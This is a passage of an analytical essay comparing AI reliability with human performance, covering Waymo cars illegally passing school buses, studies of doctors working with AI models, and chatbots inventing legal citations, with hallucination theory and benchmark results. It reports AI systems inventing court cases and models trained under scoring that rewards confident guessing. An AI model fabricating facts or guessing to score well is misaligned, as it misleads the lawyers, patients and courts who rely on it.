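A further weakness is that the software changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too few crashes for firm conclusions. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of those miles are weak evidence about the version now on the road. He takes the school-bus incidents as proof that the software can lose an ability between releases. Alternatively, the cars may always have made this mistake without anyone noticing.

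### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Most of the evidence since then has come from Austin, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

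School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* covers the dispute there. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations, five of them after that letter. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars, but two or three more violations followed. The total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

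Waymo finished updating the software in all affected cars on 17 November. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that the company believed the cars now handled school buses better than people do. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but it covered this same update, so no car had to go to a workshop. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

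On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the update. Most of Austin's 24 violations came before the update, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, so NHTSA's list is probably much longer than the two districts' lists combined. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

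Waymo's explanation, in the recall notice Koopman quotes, is that the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. In Reason's classification, this would be a mistake rather than a slip. Koopman does not think this explanation fits the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed.

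### 12 January 2026

One incident also involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software asked a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but not steer it, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles, including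 the Waymo, had passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Until the remote assistant answered, the Waymo had behaved better than the four drivers who passed before it. Remote assistance is a form of recovery, but here it turned a correct stop into a violation. The software was also partly at fault, because it needed help to recognise flashing lights in daylight and then acted on an answer that its own camera images could have shown to be wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

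### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. On one day in the 2025–2026 school year, 101,334 American school bus drivers, about a quarter of the total, counted 56,024 vehicles doing so. The state officials who run the survey estimate from this count that there are 38.4 million violations a year, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. Some of the offending drivers know they are breaking the law, and others look at the bus but don't register it.

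The survey counts violations but not the drivers who stopped, so it gives no failure rate. The psychologist Michael Hout has urged researchers to collect the missing denominators, such as the number of legal stops. Waymo can count its own cars' encounters with school buses, but in a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026), its safety chief put the number only at "thousands" a week. The safety chief also expressed confidence that Waymo's cars do better around school buses than people do.

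Critics have compared violations per vehicle instead. Koopman compares Austin's 24 violations with a local fleet of about 200 Waymos, a rate of 12 per cent. The district issued more than 7,000 violations in all, equal to about 1 per cent of the area's cars by Koopman's estimate. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion article in School Transportation News, puts the gap at 65 to one.

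Neither comparison accounts for how much more a taxi drives than a private car. Waymo's 4 million miles a week come to more than 1,000 per car, even if its fleet had grown by a quarter since the recall, while an ordinary American car covers perhaps 200 to 250. If a Waymo meets five times as many school buses as a private car, Koopman's gap shrinks from about twelvefold to little more than twofold. These estimates are too rough to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at this task, so the available numbers support neither Waymo's claim to be better nor the claim that it is many times worse.

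Behaviour after a violation is easier to compare. About 98 per cent of the people who received a ticket in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second one, whereas Waymo's cars went on making the same error after two announced fixes. Treating 200 cars as a single repeat offender is unfair when counting encounters, but it is reasonable when judging corrections, because the cars run the same software. A successful fix should reach all of them at once, whereas the police have to ticket human drivers one at a time. An unsuccessful fix leaves the whole fleet with the fault.

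### How much safer the cars should be

Surveys suggest that most people would not accept a driverless car that only matched human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. Liu and colleagues compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

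Waymo's record passes the first of these tests but fails the second. Its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and about 19 times fewer serious ones.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants to examine why people demand extreme safety from driverless cars. They attribute the demand partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will expect a car that is safer than the average driver to be less safe than their own driving. The belief may well be true of a sober and attentive driver, so some of the demand is reasonable, but only a minority of drivers can be much better than most.

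In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled road deaths under different policies. They found that allowing driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than people generally saves more lives than waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and cars that are 10 per cent safer could replace them all today. That would save 4,000 lives a year, or 60,000 over 15 years. A country that instead waited 15 years for cars that are 90 per cent safer would have 60,000 more deaths in that time. It could make up for them later only if early use would have delayed the better cars, for instance because a terrible crash led to a ban. If experience on the road would have sped up improvement, waiting would lead to even more deaths.

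Averages of this kind would show Waymo's cars as much safer than human drivers even if the cars hit a child at a school bus every few weeks. Suppose each of the 30 school-bus violations that the Austin and Atlanta schools documented had seriously injured a child. Waymo would then have had about 33 serious crashes instead of three, still 43 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Its rate for all injury crashes would have risen from 0.67 to 0.78 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77.

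Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each kind of situation. This standard is far short of perfection, since careful drivers also crash, but it does not let good performance at intersections make up for bad performance around school buses. Koopman wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses that were loading or unloading until it solved the problem, for example by avoiding known stops at the scheduled times. A reader replied that it may be worth accepting a car that is worse in a few rare situations if it saves many lives overall.

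The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Austin asked for a pause at certain hours, which would do much less harm than keeping driverless cars off the road for years. The pause would still have led to more injury crashes, about 2.7 for every million miles handed back to human drivers at Waymo's Austin rates. Avoiding only the bus stops would have caused fewer crashes. The extra crashes have to be weighed against the chance that a Waymo hits a child while passing a bus, which nobody can estimate well from a few dozen violations without a collision.

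No human driver could meet the district's demand for a guarantee either, but Waymo could demonstrate a very low failure rate. If its cars met 30,000 stopped buses in a row without a violation, the rule of three would put their failure rate below one in 10,000 under those conditions. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take 15 weeks.

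## Doctors and AI on the same patients

Doctors and AI models can work from the same case notes, so specialists can grade both answers directly. Waymo's analysts, by contrast, have to estimate what a person would have done. Most comparisons between doctors and AI use written cases, but researchers in Nairobi have also tested an AI tool in thousands of real patient visits.

### How often doctors misdiagnose

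Hospitals do not systematically count misdiagnoses, so researchers look for them in malpractice claims, autopsies and surveys, or ask doctors to review patients' records. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* uses a common definition of misdiagnosis, a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. This excludes illnesses that nobody could have recognised at the time.

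*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and Schaffer, 2023) estimates that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. It combines error rates from earlier research with estimates of how many people get each disease. It first covers three groups of dangerous diseases, which are cancers, infections, and vascular events such as strokes. Doctors misdiagnosed 11.1 per cent of the 13.7 million cases of these diseases each year, and 4.4 per cent of all cases, or about 600,000, ended in death or permanent disability as a result. Extrapolating to all other diseases brings the total to 795,000. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error*.

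The diagnostic error rate depends heavily on what is counted. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7 per cent of American emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3 per cent lead to serious harm. These rates are lower partly because most emergency patients do not have a dangerous disease. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* recounts that ten organisations of emergency doctors disputed the underlying data and conclusions. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 347 hospital inpatients and found that 52 (15 per cent) had been misdiagnosed, five of whom suffered major harm.

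Doctors also diagnose some diseases much more reliably than others. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker explains that they miss about 1.5 per cent of heart attacks but 17.5 per cent of strokes. That is nearly two nines of reliability for heart attacks and less than one for strokes, although the two are about equally common. Newman-Toker thinks efforts to improve stroke diagnosis could copy what worked for heart attacks.

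### Grading advice by the harm it could do

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI models on 100 cases in which primary care doctors had written to specialists at Stanford for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, eight AI models proposed actions a doctor might take, both sensible and harmful. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions.

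Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 (taking it could do severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could do severe harm). Ratings of 4 to 6 mark actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and sending her to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with preventive drugs, which the study gives as an example of a weaker answer.

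Wu and colleagues updated the study in mid-2026 with newer models, 1,000 variants of the cases and a new automatic grader. Because the grading changed, comparing results from the two versions does not measure progress over time.

| | December 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 | 24 |
| Cases with at least one severe error, best to worst system | 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Share of severe errors that were omissions | 77% | over 80% |
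| Cases with a severe error if the advice is always to do nothing | 29% | 37% |

Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. These are hard to catch because an incomplete answer can look complete. Tools that search medical references before answering did better than general-purpose models.

For the first version, ten internal medicine physicians also answered 30 of the cases, using the internet but no AI. On a safety score out of 100 that weights errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average model was more likely than the physicians to recommend every important action.

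Ten physicians are a small sample, and the grading is strict. Actions that an answer implies but does not state often count as omissions, and generalists may not think it is their job to spell out all counselling and follow-up. The cases were also hard enough for a doctor to have asked a specialist. Even the best system's 2.9 per cent cannot be compared with the 4.4 per cent of dangerous-disease cases in which misdiagnosis does serious harm, because the first figure is potential harm from written advice on difficult cases and the second is an estimate of harm patients suffered.

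### An AI check in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025 it gave half of them AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal, but they can then proceed without changing anything.

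*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI tool. Physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had used the tool. After a month for staff to get used to it, those with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it.

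These rates are far above the American ones partly because the graders counted any clinically meaningful shortcoming in the notes, including missing follow-up instructions. The graders also often disagreed. Two physicians judging whether the same visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The AI did not clearly improve patients' health. When Penda telephoned eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38 per cent of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor measure of care, since patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely than others to seek further help elsewhere. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse it.

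Penda reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Even if staff had reported every such case, the rule of three would give only 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 6,900 visits. Two of the reports concerned deaths that the tool might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and so could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen its alerts, which were unreliable in the first weeks.

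A later randomised trial covered 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

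Better decisions may still help patients. About 98 per cent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

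### Doctor, model or both

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, collects results that mostly contradict the natural expectation that a doctor with AI will do better than either alone. Three of the studies it cites tested doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
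| Treatment decisions, five written cases, GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases, a version of PaLM 2 | 44% | 52% | 59% |

These models are now old, but newer trials have had similar results. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors using the AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

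Written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. OpenAI's o1 also did better than doctors on 76 real emergency cases, but it too worked only from text. It found the exact diagnosis or one close to it in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for the doctors.

The combination disappoints partly because doctors leave good advice unused. For the 2026 version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians work through six cases each, two of them with GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their plans, but many hardly used it, and those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. The model often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. The physicians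 and the model therefore made partly different errors, which is when a second checker helps most.

The Nairobi trial found the same problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought 72 per cent of these decisions were unjustified. In the earlier study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35 and 40 per cent to 20 per cent after Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues.

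### When the AI is wrong

Doctors also accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the experiment measures how far people defer to a supposed AI, not how often real products mislead them.

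Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a working language model system with 46 physicians. The physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw the system's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

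In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. The physician deferred to the system in 17 of these. That happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the physician thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the other 25. These are small numbers, but the difference is large. Citations are supposed to let doctors check the system, but here they also made its errors more convincing.

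Over-reliance varies widely between studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and overturn 38 right ones, out of 560. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made harmful errors by adopting wrong AI answers in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2 per cent. But the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists made such errors in 10 per cent of the readings where it was wrong.

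Wu and colleagues warn that more capable systems can increase the risk, because doctors will find the remaining errors harder to notice. Two factors determine how often wrong advice spoils a right answer:

spoiled answers = share of cases where only the doctor is right × share of those where the doctor gives in

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model made such errors in 6.5 per cent of decisions and doctors gave in to 35 per cent of them, so the errors spoiled 2.3 per cent of all decisions. If a better model made such errors a tenth as often, they would spoil only 0.65 per cent of decisions even if doctors always gave in. A better model can therefore reduce this kind of harm even if doctors stop resisting it, provided hospitals keep their other safeguards.

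### When there is no doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Mollick's test, which compares AI with the best available human, is much easier for AI to pass where doctors are this scarce. In NOHARM, always advising the patient to do nothing risked severe harm in more cases than the worst AI system did.

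Omissions also matter less in this comparison. If a model does not mention a critical test that a specialist would have ordered, a patient who relied on the model instead of the specialist is worse off, but a patient who had no doctor is not, unless the answer reassures them so much that they stop looking for help. Omissions account for more than three-quarters of the severe errors, so most of those errors do not count against the models here, though harmful recommendations, such as a dangerous drug, still do.

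NOHARM probably overstates the case for using AI without a doctor. Its cases all needed some action, whereas many everyday illnesses pass without treatment. A doctor also wrote the case notes, while a patient alone has to know which symptoms to mention. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients with biased beliefs about their illness, and the diagnostic accuracy of all six models fell markedly. In a study cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), physicians rated 5 to 13 per cent of chatbot answers to real patients' questions as unsafe. That is about one nine of reliability, and a patient using a chatbot alone has no clinician to catch the errors.

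Many patients see a clinician who has nobody more senior to ask. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of people who die from treatable conditions had already reached the health system, so checking the care they receive could matter as much as reaching those who get none. At Penda, the model cost about four US cents per patient, and clinicians who had it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

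## Invented facts in court filings and chatbot answers

Physicians who grade medical notes often disagree about whether a note contains an error. Errors in legal citations are easier to confirm, because a court either decided a case or did not. Since 2023, judges have caught many people citing cases that a chatbot made up. AI researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

### Fake cases in court

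The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline over an injured knee. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a federal court in Manhattan citing decisions that nobody could find. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague had signed the brief without checking it. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

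Later penalties have often been heavier. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that two lawyers were ordered to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group who repeated the mistake, replacing a brief that contained fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

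A person signed or submitted each of these filings. In American federal courts, the signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. An invented case therefore reaches a judge only if the model makes it up and a person fails to look it up. The check takes minutes, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for it. A lawyer who skips it is usually breaking a known rule, like the technicians who ignored their written procedures. But most of the known incidents involve people representing themselves, who may not know the rule or how to check.

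Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that point. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions, but he thinks the decline is real and mostly due to better models. Meanwhile, in a survey that Hicks cites, the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work rose from 80 per cent in 2025 to 96 per cent in 2026. If use grew similarly among other people, failures per use have fallen faster than the number of cases.

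Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also misses every fake case that no judge noticed. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

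### Why a base model makes things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented facts to two stages of training. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no alignment training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will generally produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

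Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Suppose a model has to sort a list in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as its training text, and half are random falsehoods. It can do this with its own probabilities, by accepting any statement that it would write with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that

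error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (explained below) is usually small after pretraining.

The model can sort a statement wrongly by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. If it accepts a falsehood, it must also write that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. Rejecting truths leads to written errors less directly, because a well-calibrated model gives the statements it rejects about the same total probability as they have in the training text, and so still writes some of them. Those are usually false, since far more of the possible statements are false than true. The factor of 2 appears because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the list.

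V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a person's birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

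The sorting error is large for arbitrary facts that the model has never seen, since no rule leads from a person's name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. About 20 per cent of further mentions would then concern someone new. A calibrated base model gives about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen, and it nearly always gets them wrong, so its error rate is at least about 20 per cent. At this scale, the proof's correction terms lower that minimum by only about one percentage point.

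Legal citations, like birthdays, have a format that is easy to learn, but nobody can work out the volume and page where a decision appears from the parties' names, and many decisions are rarely cited. A model should do much better on landmark cases, just as large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, did not distinguish true statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under that version, a model that learned from Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many errors, which models can copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their lower bound.

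### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. The tenth may rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented details. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its ignorance.

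Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so guessing pays only above the stated threshold.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and each has a 20 per cent chance of guessing any of the others correctly. If one model responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and the other guesses, the guessing model will on average get 8 more right and 32 wrong.

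| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence when many other benchmarks reward guessing. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train any models under the new scoring to see how much it would help.

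They also reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A system that answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would be of little use for most purposes. Their minimum error rate applies to calibrated base models, and developers can get below it by training a model to abstain or letting it look things up.

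Looking things up does not prevent every error. If a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Some errors also don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### A proof that every model must err

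Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and a "ground truth", which can be any function a computer could calculate. They prove that every model, whatever its design or training, hallucinates on at least one such function.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, in which each stage of a model's training has its own entry, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on.

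| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the true answer to each question must instead differ from the answers of all models up to that question's number, each model is wrong infinitely often. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question.

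The proof is mathematically sound but has little bearing on practice. It defines the correct answers so that the models will get some wrong, and therefore shows only that no model would be right in every conceivable world. It does not identify a question about birthdays or case law that a model must get wrong. It also applies to anything that computes its answers, including a legal database, and to people as well if a computer could in principle reproduce their thinking. It therefore gives no reason to trust an AI model less than a person.

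Xu and colleagues name some real problems that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes time that grows exponentially with n. There are also questions in logic that no algorithm can answer. But a model can decline to answer such questions, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that their general theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge, such as one with a search engine.

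The proof also doesn't give a failure rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that hallucinations can be made as rare as anyone likes. Errors on infinitely many questions may hardly matter if people almost never ask those questions. For example, there is some length that only one question in a billion exceeds. The number of shorter questions is finite, so a model could in principle learn to answer them all correctly, although there are far too many to do this by brute force.

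Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without external aids or human control. That may have been good advice in 2024, but whether it is good advice depends on how often models err, which their theorem does not show.

### How often current models are wrong

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures factual errors with 3,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer them without tools, so they cannot search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from early November 2026, including a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, was the most accurate model, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The published scores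 imply roughly these results:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 69 per cent. So when Claude Fable 5.1 fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining, but it is not wrong on 69 per cent of all questions.

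Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer looking for precedents should clearly prefer it, but someone collecting ideas to check later might not.

A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but its net score implies that it answered no more than about half the questions correctly. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of all, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can store far fewer facts than the leading ones.

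Scoring of this kind has started to reward caution. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence gives 10 of its 100 points for accuracy on these questions and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The cautious model in the earlier example would get 11 of those 15 points, and the guessing model would get 6.8. Scores have also risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported net scores only slightly above zero for frontier models. A year later the best model scored 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

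These error rates are for hard questions answered from memory, so they are probably higher than in everyday use. Tests with search or source documents use different questions, so their results cannot be compared directly with these rates. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT, 4.8 per cent of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error when it could reason and search the web, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier model o3.

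Specialised legal tools have done worse. Magesh and colleagues, in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering, though those tools are now old. Even when a model only has to summarise a text, it can add things that are not in it. Voss gives July 2026 rates for this of 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

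### How often people misquote their sources

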